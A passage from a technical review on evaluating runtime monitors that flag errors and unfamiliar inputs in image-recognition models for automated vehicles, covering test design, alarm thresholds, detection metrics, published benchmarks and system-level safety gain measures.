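Recorded failures don't have this problem, but they are specific to the model that produced them. After retraining, the new model may get the old cases right and make new mistakes elsewhere, so the team has to rerun it on the old images before counting them as errors.

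Field data needs careful sampling. In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues suggest storing the inputs that a monitor flags, because they can help to build later test sets. This is a convenient way to find difficult images, but it cannot reveal the miss rate, because the missed errors are all among the images the monitor did not flag. In the running example, a team that labelled only the 5,850 flagged images would find 900 errors and none of the 100 misses. To estimate the miss rate, the team would also have to label a random sample of the other 94,150 images, which is tedious because only about one in 940 of them contains an error.

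### Keeping the test fair

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) sets three conditions for test data. The developers must not have used it to train or tune the system, it must represent the conditions of use, and its labels must be correct.

The first condition covers the model, the monitor and all the monitor's settings, including its threshold. Ferreira and colleagues adopted the same rule for their benchmark and tuned the monitors on ordinary data only. However, they made the corrupted test images, such as signs with added snow, from the images they had used to train the model and build the monitors. A model may recognise a snowy sign more easily if it was trained on the original image, so a stricter test would corrupt only images that had not been used for the model or the monitor.

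Near-duplicates can break the rule even when no image appears twice. Dario and colleagues used images that show the same runway many times from slightly different positions. If they had split the images at random, almost every runway would have appeared on both sides of the split, and a good result might only have shown that the model had memorized the runways. They split the data by runway instead, using 6,410 images of 22 runways for training, 1,458 images of five others for validation, and 2,212 images of another 79 for the final test. For driving footage, the equivalent is to keep a whole drive or a whole town on one side of the split, since consecutive video frames are nearly identical.

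The team should also test monitors that learn from failures on entire families of threats, such as snow or darkness, that were kept out of training and tuning. If a monitor has learned from haze and blur, testing it on more haze and blur shows only that it can recognise the threats its designers expected. The team can leave out one family at a time, rebuild the monitor, and test it on the missing family. Leaving out only the strongest haze is not enough, because the monitor has already learned what haze looks like.

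The families also need to be broad, but results can differ widely even within a broad family. In the runway experiment, the OOD monitor caught every model error on images with medium-strength defocus blur but only about 16% of the errors on images with medium-strength frosted blur. Testing only defocus blur would have given a badly misleading picture of how well the monitor handles blur in general.

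Wrong labels can also distort the results. In a worked example, Kläs and colleagues assume that 0.1% of labels are wrong. At that rate, 100 of the 100,000 images in the running example would be mislabeled, as many as the errors that the monitor missed. These mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly, because images that are hard for people to label are often hard for the model too. Having several people label the same images lets the team estimate how common such mistakes are.

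### Weighting by how often each situation occurs

A good test set contains far more fog, unknown objects and broken sensors than an ordinary journey does, because otherwise it would contain too few errors of each kind to measure how often the monitor misses them. The monitor's overall miss rate on this set can therefore differ from its miss rate in use. To estimate the rate in use, the team has to weight each situation by how often it occurs there.

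Suppose a situation s makes up a share w_s of all inputs, the model's error rate there is e_s, and the monitor's miss rate there is m_s. The two overall rates are then:

undetected error rate = Σ w_s e_s m_s

miss rate = Σ w_s e_s m_s / Σ w_s e_s

The second formula divides by the model's overall error rate, so a situation counts for more if it is common or if the model often fails in it. An unweighted average of the miss rates across situations would give the wrong answer.

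Dario and colleagues' results show how much this matters. The first two rows of the table come from their tests of the OOD monitor, and the last two rows combine the first two in invented proportions.

| Test images | Model wrong | Model wrong and monitor silent | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 20.2% | 16.1% | 80% |
| Heavy artificial fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 4% |
| Half uncorrupted, half fog | 24.8% | 8.7% | 35% |
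| 99% uncorrupted, 1% fog | 20.3% | 16.0% | 79% |

The monitor is the same in every row. In a test with equal numbers of clear and foggy images, it would miss about a third of the model's errors, but on flights where heavy fog is rare, it would miss almost four in five.

The weights affect false alarms too. In heavy fog, the monitor rejected correct detections on 67% of all images, compared with 15% on the uncorrupted set. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted images because those conditions are relatively rare in practice. That is reasonable if they are rare where the aircraft flies, but an evaluation for an airport with frequent fog would need different weights and might lead to a different conclusion.

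Weights can come from weather records, vehicle logs and expert judgement. Kläs and colleagues suggest using fleet data to estimate how often a vehicle leaves its specified conditions, and they want any expert estimates to be pessimistic. They also let the estimate rise over time, because roads and signs change after the system goes into service. An attacker can choose when and where to act, so past records are a poor guide to how often a manipulated sign will appear. It therefore makes more sense to report the results for deliberate manipulation separately. Even for natural threats, the team should publish the result for each situation alongside the weighted total, so that others can apply their own weights.

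### The demand for all situations

Testers cannot assign a weight to a situation nobody has thought of, so they will find it hard to meet Ferreira and colleagues' demand that they consider all situations.

Kläs and colleagues object that there are infinitely many possible inputs outside a component's intended scope, and that nobody can reasonably test them in a representative way. For example, a component meant to recognise stop signs on public roads in Germany can end up outside its scope if the car crosses into France or if Germany changes the design of its stop signs. Developers of an out-of-scope detector have a representative sample only of inputs from inside the scope.

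With the inside sample, they can measure how often the detector raises a false alarm. They can also collect some strange images and compare two detectors on them. But they cannot justify an absolute detection rate, according to Kläs and colleagues. If a detector flags 95% of the French signs, frogs and black images in a test, the 95% applies only to that collection. Another collection might give 60%, and no one could say which was closer to what the car will encounter.

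Fleet data can only partly solve this problem. If a company records random drives, the out-of-scope images it collects form a fair sample of the out-of-scope inputs that occurred during those drives. This would support a limited claim about the past. But such inputs are rare. Kläs and colleagues use an illustrative rate of 0.05%, at which 100,000 random images would include only about 50. More importantly, the recordings cannot contain a road sign that nobody has designed yet. The objection is therefore most convincing for future changes, which are also the ones a detector of unfamiliar inputs is supposed to catch.

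Kläs and colleagues still recommend using these detectors as a last line of defence, but they doubt that the detectors should count at all in a quantitative safety argument.

### Formal limits on detecting the unfamiliar

Theoretical work has reached a related conclusion about building detectors. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any training method could learn to detect OOD inputs reliably from familiar inputs alone. They published an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, in 2024.

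Let S be a set of n familiar training examples and A(S) the detector that a training method A builds from them. R(h) is the average loss of a detector h on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which includes its mistakes in classifying the familiar ones. OOD detection is learnable if some method A satisfies

E[R(A(S)) − inf R(h)] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) → 0 as n grows,

for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration. Here, inf R(h) is the lowest loss that any available detector could approach. In words, with enough familiar data, the method must come close to the best possible detector, whatever the unfamiliar data turns out to be.

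Ordinary classification can meet a requirement of this kind without any assumptions about the data, because training and test examples come from the same source. In OOD detection, the training set contains nothing from the unfamiliar source. For example, two worlds could have the same training images of road signs, but slightly faded signs could be familiar data in one world and a new type of sign that the model has never learned in the other. The method would build the same detector in both worlds, so the detector must be wrong about faded signs in one of them.

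Fang and colleagues proved that detection is not learnable in general when familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap. Under some conditions, it is not learnable even when the two never overlap. For detectors based on fully connected networks, and data that never overlaps, they found that detection is learnable only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition because each pixel has a limited number of values, but there are so many possible images that this helps little in practice. The results are more encouraging when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

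Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, considered a weaker requirement, in which the amount of training data needed may depend on the unknown data and have no limit that anyone could state in advance. They showed that even then, detection is not always learnable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. It is learnable if the two are always more than some known distance τ apart, because a detector can then accept only inputs within τ of a training example. This detector never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. If the familiar data also fits within a region of known size, developers can work out in advance how much training data they need. Garov and Chaudhuri obtained similar positive results for data that never overlaps and whose probability density varies smoothly.

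They suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data and the standard tests have such convenient properties. This is plausible, but it makes the tests harder to interpret. A test that pairs road signs with photographs of frogs may satisfy the distance assumption, while a road with redesigned signs may not. The team cannot determine which case it is in from familiar data, however much it collects.

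These theorems rule out a general guarantee based on familiar data alone. Any claim about unfamiliar inputs therefore needs an added assumption about what those inputs are like, and the team has to defend that assumption on other grounds. Because the theorems are about training methods, they do not prove that a particular monitor will fail on a particular road.

### Claims that a test can support

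A team can limit its claims to the threats it listed and tested. For example, it can report the share of the model's errors that its monitor missed in snow, at the strengths it tested. Reviewers can then check the hazard analysis for missing threats. Tests on held-out families add some evidence about how the monitor handles surprises, but they do not give a miss rate for surprises in general, because the team chose those families too.

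Testers can make a broader claim inside the ODD because they can collect a representative sample there. Kläs and colleagues therefore accept a measured detection rate for these inputs. In their example, the model fails on about 200 of 100,000 images with stop signs, and a monitor catches 85 of these failures, or 42.5%. The team can use this rate after allowing for chance, as a later section explains. For inputs outside the ODD, Kläs and colleagues assume that the model always fails. The team then needs to estimate only how often the system leaves the ODD, not how the model would behave there.

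That assumption is harsh, but a team can soften it by adding checks whose effect it can estimate. A satellite-positioning receiver can tell whether the car is still in Germany, and engineers can estimate how reliably it does so without collecting any French road signs. Kläs and colleagues suppose that being abroad accounts for half of all out-of-scope cases and that the position check catches 99% of these. The team can then count 49.5% of all out-of-scope cases as caught. A redesigned German stop sign falls in the other half. A learned detector might well catch it, but the team can't estimate how likely that is.

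## Setting the alarm threshold and measuring detection

Most learned monitors compute a score for each image, and engineers choose the threshold at which the score triggers an alarm. A monitor's miss rate can vary widely with the threshold, so engineers have to set it before they can report how well the monitor detects errors.

### From a score to an alarm

Suppose the traffic-sign monitor in the running example gives each image a score, which is higher when the prediction is more likely to be wrong. If engineers lower the threshold, more images trigger an alarm, so the monitor catches more errors but also rejects more correct predictions. The middle row below shows the running example, and the other two rows show invented results for the same monitor at different thresholds.

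| Threshold | Errors caught (of 1,000) | False alarms (of 99,000) | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 990 | 40% | 1% |
| Middle | 900 | 4,950 | 10% | 5% |
| Low | 970 | 19,800 | 3% | 20% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 300 more errors and adds 3,960 false alarms, about 13 for each extra error caught. Lowering it from middle to low catches only 70 more errors and adds 14,850 false alarms, about 212 for each. Whether the extra detections justify the false alarms depends on what the car does after an alarm, which the detection figures don't measure.

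Engineers often set the threshold using familiar data alone, for example so that the monitor accepts 95% of ordinary images. Conformal calibration, a more formal version of this, uses scores from successful runs to choose a threshold that only a small share of such runs would exceed. If later runs come from the same conditions, the chance of a false alarm in a successful run stays below a stated limit. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies this method, with a limit of 5%, to models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The method doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses.

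The false-alarm rate can rise sharply when conditions change. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) examines an alarm that detects changes in a classifier's scores. On mixed traffic from real use, the alarm's false-alarm rate was 5.4 times as high when engineers did not recalibrate it on representative traffic.

### Measures at a single threshold

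Accuracy is misleading when errors are rare. In the running example, the monitor's accuracy is 94.95%, but a monitor that never raises an alarm would have an accuracy of 99%.

Recall (1 minus the miss rate) is 90% here. It doesn't count false alarms, so a monitor that rejected every image would have a recall of 100%. Precision is 15.4%, because only 900 of the 5,850 alarms are justified. About 85% of alarms are false even though the monitor rejects only 5% of correct predictions, because correct predictions far outnumber errors. Precision doesn't count missed errors, so it would be 100% for a monitor that raised a single correct alarm in 100,000 images.

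The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines all four possible outcomes. Let C be the number of errors caught, M the errors missed, F the false alarms and S the correct predictions that the monitor accepts. Then:

MCC = (C × S − F × M) / √((C + F)(C + M)(S + F)(S + M))

A perfect monitor has an MCC of 1, one that guesses at random scores about 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1. The running example gives about 0.36. For a monitor that never raises an alarm, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which testers usually count as 0. Such a monitor therefore gets no positive score under MCC, though it can under accuracy.

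But MCC doesn't account for the fact that a missed error may be much more dangerous than a false alarm. With the high threshold in the table above, MCC rises to 0.47, and with the low one it falls to 0.19. A team that maximized MCC would therefore choose the high threshold, where the monitor misses 40% of the model's errors.

Precision and MCC also depend on how many errors the model makes on the test set. The next table varies only the share of images that the model gets wrong. The monitor's miss rate stays at 10% and its false-alarm rate at 5%.

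| Share of test images the model gets wrong | Accuracy | Precision | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.95% | 15.4% | 0.36 |
| 10% | 94.5% | 66.7% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 92.5% | 94.7% | 0.85 |

A monitor's precision or MCC can be far higher on a test set full of difficult images than on an ordinary journey. If a team reports the miss rate, the false-alarm rate and the model's error rate, readers can calculate the other measures for whatever mix of images they expect.

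### Tuning with and without the threats to come

A team can choose a threshold by trying many values on a tuning set of labelled images and keeping the best one. The team also has to decide what to put in the tuning set, because the monitor may later face threats for which the team has no examples. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, measured how much this choice matters.

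The experiments used the same three datasets, two network designs and nine threats as Guérin and colleagues. The threats covered unknown classes, altered images and deliberate attacks. Applying four monitoring methods, including Outside-the-Box, to each combination of dataset and network design produced 24 monitors. Each test mixed ordinary images with images from one threat, and an alarm counted as correct if the network had misclassified the image.

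Dang and colleagues compared four versions of the tuning set, all containing ordinary images that were not in the test. One version contained nothing else, and the others added separate images of the target threat, images of the eight other threats, or both.

They also had to define the "best" threshold. At first they used F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

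In 116 of 864 runs, this produced a useless monitor, with a threshold so low that it rejected every test image. Dang and colleagues blame the imbalance between errors and correct predictions in many of the tuning sets. For example, if 90% of the images in a tuning set are errors, a monitor that rejects everything has a recall of 100% and a precision of 90%, for an F1 of 0.95. When errors are rare, F1 can instead favor a threshold that is too high. In the running example, F1 is 0.46 at the high threshold, 0.26 at the middle one and 0.09 at the low one, so it favors the threshold that misses the most errors.

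They tried two remedies. The first balanced the tuning set by repeating images from the smaller group before calculating F1. The second replaced F1 with the g-mean, the square root of the product of recall and the share of correct predictions that the monitor accepts. The g-mean does not depend on how common errors are, and it is zero for a monitor that rejects everything. Monitors tuned with balanced F1 generally caught more errors, while those tuned with the g-mean raised fewer false alarms.

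Adding images of only the target threat to the tuning set gave the best results. Without examples of the target threat, it was best to tune on ordinary images alone, using the g-mean, rather than add images of the other eight threats. When the set already included those eight threats, adding the target threat made no significant difference because its images were heavily outnumbered.

Adding more examples of danger when setting a threshold can make the threshold worse. Dang and colleagues explain why, using a monitor based on the distance between activations and tested on one type of deliberate attack. The other threats included strongly altered images that the network still classified correctly and barely altered ones that it got wrong, so the scores for correct predictions and errors spread out and overlapped. The threshold chosen with balanced F1 was too low because that metric favored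 catching errors, and the one chosen with the g-mean was too high because that metric favored avoiding false alarms.

These findings are a problem because a monitor is supposed to catch threats that engineers did not expect. Dang and colleagues point out that engineers who had examples of a threat would normally use them to train the model. They conclude that a monitor tuned without such examples will not perform as well as one tuned with them, and that earlier tests may have been too optimistic because they assumed the examples were available. The study ranked the four approaches over 216 cases, so its results show which did better more consistently, but not how many more errors a team should expect to miss. The results also leave open whether a narrower set of threats would help, such as several kinds of fog for a car that will be driven in fog.

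### Measures that cover every threshold

Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For a monitor meant to catch errors, the curve plots the share of errors caught against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUROC is then the probability that a random error gets a higher alarm score than a random correct prediction.

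Joining the ROC points for the three thresholds in the first table with straight lines gives a high AUROC, about 0.96, even though most of the monitor's alarms are false. AUROC can't show this problem because it doesn't depend on how common errors are. It also gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use. In this example, about four-fifths of the area comes from false-alarm rates above 20%, where the car would discard more than one in five correct predictions.

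A high AUROC means that a good threshold exists, but Dang and colleagues stress that engineers may not be able to find it in advance.

Another common measure is the false-alarm rate at a fixed recall, usually 95%. Testers find the threshold at which the monitor catches 95% of the errors and report the percentage of correct predictions it rejects there, which would be roughly 16% in the running example. This rate is easier to interpret than an area, but it describes only one point on the curve, and a monitor that does well there may do badly at a recall of 99%. Testers also need the errors in the test set to find the threshold, and engineers preparing a car for unknown threats don't have those errors.

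Testers can instead fix the false-alarm rate, often at 5%, and report the miss rate, which is 10% in the running example. Engineers can set the threshold for this false-alarm rate in advance using ordinary images, though the rate may change on the road. Dang and colleagues found that monitors caught fewer errors with this method than with thresholds chosen by the g-mean, regardless of the tuning set. The 5% rate is a research convention, and a team would need its own reason to adopt it.

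### Monitors that output a probability

Some monitors output a probability. It is calibrated if it matches how often the event happens. For example, about 80% of the predictions a monitor rates as 80% likely to be right should be right. A calibrated probability makes the threshold easier to choose. If a missed error is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the monitor should raise an alarm whenever the probability of an error is above 1 in 20, or 5%.

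Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, studied systems that engineers had proved safe under certain assumptions, for example about sensor noise. Each monitor estimates the probability that one assumption still holds. They used three measures of how far these estimates are from the truth:

- The expected calibration error is the average gap between the monitor's probability and how often the assumption actually holds.
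- The maximum calibration error is the largest such gap at any probability.
- The conservative calibration error, which they introduced, is the largest gap in the dangerous direction, where the monitor is too confident.

If the monitor's output is p and the assumption is A, the last measure is:

conservative calibration error = max over p of [p − Pr(A | output = p)]

Suppose a monitor outputs 0.9 in half of all cases and 0.5 in the other half, and the assumption holds in 80% of the first group and 70% of the second. The monitor is overconfident by 0.1 in the first group and underconfident by 0.2 in the second. Its expected error is 0.15, its maximum error is 0.2 and its conservative error is 0.1. The conservative error leaves out the second group because underconfidence leads only to false alarms, which Ruchkin and colleagues treat as safe. That is debatable for a car that brakes hard at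 every alarm. A conservative error of zero or less means that the monitor is never overconfident.

The average error can hide serious overconfidence. In one experiment with a car that had to climb a hill, a monitor had an expected error of only 0.02 but a conservative error of 0.15. The monitor was also calibrated only for the assumption it was built to monitor. When Ruchkin and colleagues used its output to predict whether the car would meet its safety requirement, the expected error rose to 0.29 and the conservative error to 0.46.

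Engineers can correct a monitor's probabilities by fitting a curve to separate labelled data. Ruchkin and colleagues weighted the fit to penalize overconfidence more heavily, but reducing one type of error may increase another. For an underwater vehicle following a pipeline, they estimated the overall probability of safety by multiplying the outputs of two monitors. The expected error was 0.11 and the conservative error was 0.18. Squaring the product lowered every estimate. This reduced the conservative error to −0.04, so the estimates were no longer too confident on average across the test runs, but it raised the expected error to 0.24.

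A well-calibrated monitor can still fail to detect errors. In the running example, a monitor that gave every prediction a 99% chance of being right would be perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't detect errors because it would give them the same score as correct predictions. Calibration on clear images also may not hold in fog, where the model may be wrong much more often at the same stated probability.

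### The 79-dataset benchmark of 2021

Ferreira and colleagues encountered many of these problems in their 2021 benchmark. They tested one monitor for each of the three things a monitor can examine: the network's input, its activations and its output. ALOOC tries to rebuild the input image and measures the error, their variant of Outside-the-Box uses the activations, and ODIN rescales the output scores. All three monitored LeNet, a simple network with about 100,000 parameters.

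The table gives some of the MCC values for detecting unfamiliar images, which is a different task from detecting errors.

| Test | ALOOC | Outside-the-Box variant | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| German signs, with Belgian signs as unknown classes | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| German signs, deliberate attack | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| German signs, heavy snow | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| German signs, heavy fog | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
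| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10), heavy fog | 0.47 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

Many of the values are near zero, which is what random guessing would give. ODIN had the best result on more of the 79 datasets than either of the others, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant.

On the same set of traffic signs, ALOOC did very well in heavy snow and worse than guessing in heavy fog. Based on the other published figures, it appears to have rejected 29% of the familiar images in both tests and flagged every snowy image but only 7% of the foggy ones. This reading treats familiar images as the "positive" class, although the paper defines it the opposite way, because under the paper's definition the same rates would give an MCC below 0.6 in snow instead of the published 0.81.

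Ferreira and colleagues also scored the output of the whole system, with the monitor cancelling every prediction it flagged. On familiar traffic signs, adding a monitor lowered the MCC from 0.96 to between 0.50 and 0.64. On familiar CIFAR-10 images, the MCC fell from 0.74 to between 0.53 and 0.64. The monitors could only cancel predictions, so the scores fell because they discarded correct ones. This is a serious loss of useful output, but it doesn't show that a car would have more accidents.

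The monitors were also slow compared with the small network. In the tests with unknown classes, monitoring took about 96% of the total processing time, and ALOOC needed 0.22 seconds per image.

Some of the poor results may be due to the thresholds. The original papers on ALOOC and ODIN did not specify how to set one for this use, so Ferreira and colleagues had to choose. For ALOOC, they used the average rebuilding error of each class in training. Some ordinary images must be above that average unless every image in a class has the same error, so this choice almost guarantees false alarms. For ODIN, they used the lowest confidence value it gave on the training data. They acknowledge that other choices would have produced different results.

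ODIN's developers had also used unfamiliar data to tune it. Ferreira and colleagues considered it more realistic to tune on familiar data alone and said that doing so drastically reduced performance, which fits what Dang and colleagues later found. The benchmark therefore can't separate the quality of the scores from the quality of the thresholds. It also tested only one small network and didn't use a vehicle or simulator. Its conclusion that these monitors did not inspire enough confidence for safety-critical use was reasonable for the monitors as tested in 2021, but the benchmark doesn't establish the same for learned monitors in general.

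### Later comparisons

In the next large benchmark, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared scores without fixing a threshold. They noted that four research fields were trying to detect a classifier's failures, each with its own tests. They compared methods from all four on six image collections, including wildlife photographs and medical tissue images, and two types of network. The tests covered ordinary images, corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes, and unknown classes.

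None of the published methods beat a simple baseline across this range. The baseline was the network's highest class score, either from a single run or averaged over 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). Methods designed to detect OOD inputs did best when the unknown classes were very different from the training data, but the baselines did much better on corrupted images and unfamiliar varieties of known classes.

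The baseline was the best available method, but it was still not good enough. Jaeger and colleagues measured performance with the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). To calculate it, testers rank the predictions by confidence and accept a growing share of them, starting with the most confident. They record the error rate among the accepted predictions at each step, then average these rates. With the stronger network, the single-run baseline had an average error rate of 0.009% on ordinary tissue images and 6.25% on unfamiliar varieties.

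They preferred AURC to AUROC because some monitoring methods change the model itself. Such a method could raise its AUROC while making the model worse, by adding errors that are easy to detect. ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than the dropout baseline on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and the baseline did better on both datasets when measured by AURC, which reflects accuracy as well as error detection.

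Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can distort an evaluation, an error any team could make. Networks calculate class scores with limited numerical precision, so very high scores can all round to exactly 1 and become impossible to rank. With the stronger network on CIFAR-10, the baseline's AUROC was 0.95 with 64-bit numbers, 0.86 with the usual 32-bit numbers and 0.69 with 16-bit numbers. An evaluation could therefore underrate the simplest monitor because its scores were stored with too little precision.

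Two years later, a team that included Jaeger showed that AURC gives far too much weight to a few confident errors (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*). If a system accepts only its ten most confident predictions out of 100,000 and one is wrong, the error rate among accepted predictions is 10%, but undetected errors make up only 0.001% of all images. AURC averages the error rate among accepted predictions, so one highly confident error can dominate the result.

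Traub and colleagues proposed averaging the second kind instead, which is the undetected error rate from the running example. They call the result the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). When every error counts equally, it depends only on the model's accuracy, a, and the monitor's AUROC for detecting errors:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

In the running example, where accuracy is 99% and AUROC is 0.96, the measure is about 0.04%. It would be 0.5% for a monitor with random scores and 0.005% for a perfect one. Unlike AURC, it improves whenever the model or the monitor's ranking improves. But it averages over every threshold, so it can't replace the undetected error rate at the threshold the car will use.

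Traub and colleagues ranked 13 methods on six datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, AURC gave the better score to the method with the less accurate classifier and the worse ranking of errors. The other method scored worse because of a few high-confidence errors, out of 446, on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. A few labelling mistakes can therefore determine which monitor appears best under AURC.

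*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) similarly reports in its literature review that careful evaluations have found that elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones at detecting errors, and that a benchmark on medical images from changed conditions found no score that was best throughout. A team should therefore include the highest class score in its comparison, and choose a more complicated score only if there is clear evidence for it in the team's own data.

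### Monitizer, a tool for running such tests

Testing many monitors on many threats takes a lot of programming. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a free tool that automates much of it. The tool comes with 19 monitors, nine datasets and 15 networks, and users can add their own. It can alter a network's ordinary images, for example by blurring them, rotating them or adding noise, but users have to supply images of unknown objects or choose them from the datasets provided.

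Monitizer lets the user set a goal, such as detecting as many blurred images as possible while accepting at least 70% of ordinary ones. It then tries different settings for each monitor, including the threshold, and checks them on validation images that are not in the final test. If the user sets several goals, it shows how improving one affects the others. It reports results separately for each kind of input.

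Azeem and colleagues showed why this matters with a network that reads handwritten digits. A monitor called GradNorm had the highest AUROC in the comparison for images with added noise, at 0.89. For digits with inverted colors, its AUROC was 0 because it gave practically every inverted digit a lower alarm score than any ordinary one. Another monitor, MDS, scored 1.00 on the inverted digits but only 0.62 on noise. They left Outside-the-Box out of the comparison because it has no single threshold to vary and therefore no AUROC.

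The tool is mainly designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, so a team interested in the model's errors would have to add that goal itself. When users tune a monitor to detect blur, they give it examples of the threat used in the test. This is the most favourable of the four situations that Dang and colleagues compared, so the team still needs a separate test on held-out families of threats.

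## Measuring the monitor's effect on the safety of the whole system

In the running example, the monitor catches 900 of the model's 1,000 errors. To find out how many crashes the monitor prevents, and whether the car can still complete its journeys, a safety team also has to work out what the car does after each alarm and each missed error.

### What a detection score leaves out

A detection score counts every error equally, although misreading a stop sign as a 30 speed limit is far more dangerous than misreading a 30 limit as a 20. Some errors don't affect the car. The 2024 survey by Ferreira and colleagues gives the example of mistaking a tree for a street lamp. A prediction can also be partly right, as when a model finds four of five pedestrians, and the danger depends on whether the fifth is on the pavement or in the road.

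Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built this distinction into their definition of suitable driving conditions. They count conditions as suitable even if a camera-based detector makes errors in them, as long as the probability of a hazard stays below a chosen limit. Their monitor learns readable rules about conditions such as weather, type of street, time of day and image contrast.

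Alarms also trigger actions that can cause harm. A detection score counts a false alarm as a lost prediction, but if a car responds to one by braking hard on a highway, the driver behind may not be able to stop.

The monitor's effect on safety also depends on when it flags an error. If it flags a missed pedestrian when the car is 2 metres away, a test that scores each image separately counts this as a success, although the car can no longer stop in time. Missing an error in one video frame, on the other hand, may do no harm if the monitor catches the same error in the next. The survey cites a comparison in which simulated drives revealed safety violations that tests on stored data had missed.

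### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposed three measures of a monitor's effect on a system. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the useful service the monitor takes away.

The definitions use two scores that engineers give to every possible state of the system and its surroundings. The safety reward is high when the car drives normally and very low when it hits a pedestrian. The mission reward measures progress with the task, for example 1 when the car is moving and 0 when it is standing still. The safety return of a prediction is the sum of the safety rewards from every later time step until the drive ends, and the mission return is the same sum for mission rewards. A misread sign therefore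 lowers the safety return only if it makes a later state less safe.

Let S_f(x) be the safety return when the model f processes input x without a monitor, S_fm(x) the return when monitor m is also running, and S*(x) the return with a perfect model. Let M_f(x) and M_fm(x) be the mission returns without and with the monitor, and let p(x) describe how likely each input is. Then:

safety gain = ∫ p(x) [S_fm(x) − S_f(x)] dx

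residual hazard = ∫ p(x) [S*(x) − S_fm(x)] dx

availability cost = ∫ p(x) [M_f(x) − M_fm(x)] dx

Each integral is an average over all the inputs in the operational design domain (ODD), with likely inputs counting for more. When the first two are added together, S_fm(x) cancels out:

safety gain + residual hazard = ∫ p(x) [S*(x) − S_f(x)] dx

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the original system without a monitor. That total doesn't depend on the monitor, so every increase in safety gain reduces the residual hazard by the same amount. A gain of 0.01 is excellent if the original hazard was 0.011 and poor if it was 0.3. Dividing the gain by the original hazard gives the share of hazard removed, which makes it easier to compare monitors on different systems. The gain is negative when the reactions to alarms do more harm than they prevent, and the residual hazard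 is then larger than the original hazard.

Nobody can compute these integrals for a real car, so Guerin and colleagues introduced two approximations. The first deals with the future. Engineers can't predict everything that will follow a prediction, so they estimate the returns using whatever they have, such as a simple rule or a simulator. The second deals with the range of inputs. Engineers can't list every input in the ODD along with its right answer, so they average over n labelled test inputs instead:

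estimated safety gain = (1/n) Σ [Ŝ_fm(x_i) − Ŝ_f(x_i)]

Here, Ŝ is an estimated return. The other two measures change in the same way. The average is meaningful only if the test inputs represent the conditions of use. The estimated returns reflect the team's assumptions about the system, such as that all errors are equally dangerous. Guerin and colleagues point out that evaluations of monitors always rest on such assumptions, but evaluators rarely state them.

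### The measures in the running example

The simplest rule treats all errors as equally harmful. The safety return is 0 for an error that the monitor misses and 1 in every other case. The mission return is 0 for a correct prediction that the monitor rejects and 1 in every other case. In the running example, this gives:

- a safety gain of 900 / 100,000 = 0.009
- a residual hazard of 100 / 100,000 = 0.001
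- an availability cost of 4,950 / 100,000 = 0.0495

The gain and the residual hazard add up to the model's error rate, 0.01. Under this rule, the measures only restate the detection results. The residual hazard is the undetected error rate, and the gain divided by the model's error rate is the recall, 90%.

The results change when errors differ in severity. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 errors are dangerous, and the other 900 each do a hundredth as much harm. Suppose half of the 100 errors the monitor misses are dangerous. The original hazard is then 0.00109 and the gain is 0.000585, so the monitor removes only 54% of the hazard even though it still catches 90% of the errors.

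Harmful reactions can have an even larger effect. In the example with equally harmful errors, suppose the car brakes hard at each of the 5,850 alarms. If each stop does a tenth as much harm as an undetected error, the stops add a hazard of 0.00585, and the gain falls from 0.009 to about 0.003. If each stop does a fifth as much harm, the gain is about −0.003, and the car would be safer without the monitor. The gain is zero when each stop does 15.4% as much harm as an undetected error, a percentage equal to the monitor's precision. In general, if every alarm triggers the same reaction, the monitor improves safety only if the harm of one reaction divided by the harm of an undetected error is less than the monitor's precision.

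The best threshold also depends on how harmful a reaction is. The table shows the safety gain at the three invented thresholds used earlier, where the monitor caught 600, 900 and 970 errors.

| Harm of one stop, relative to an undetected error | High threshold | Middle threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0060 | 0.0089 | 0.0095 |
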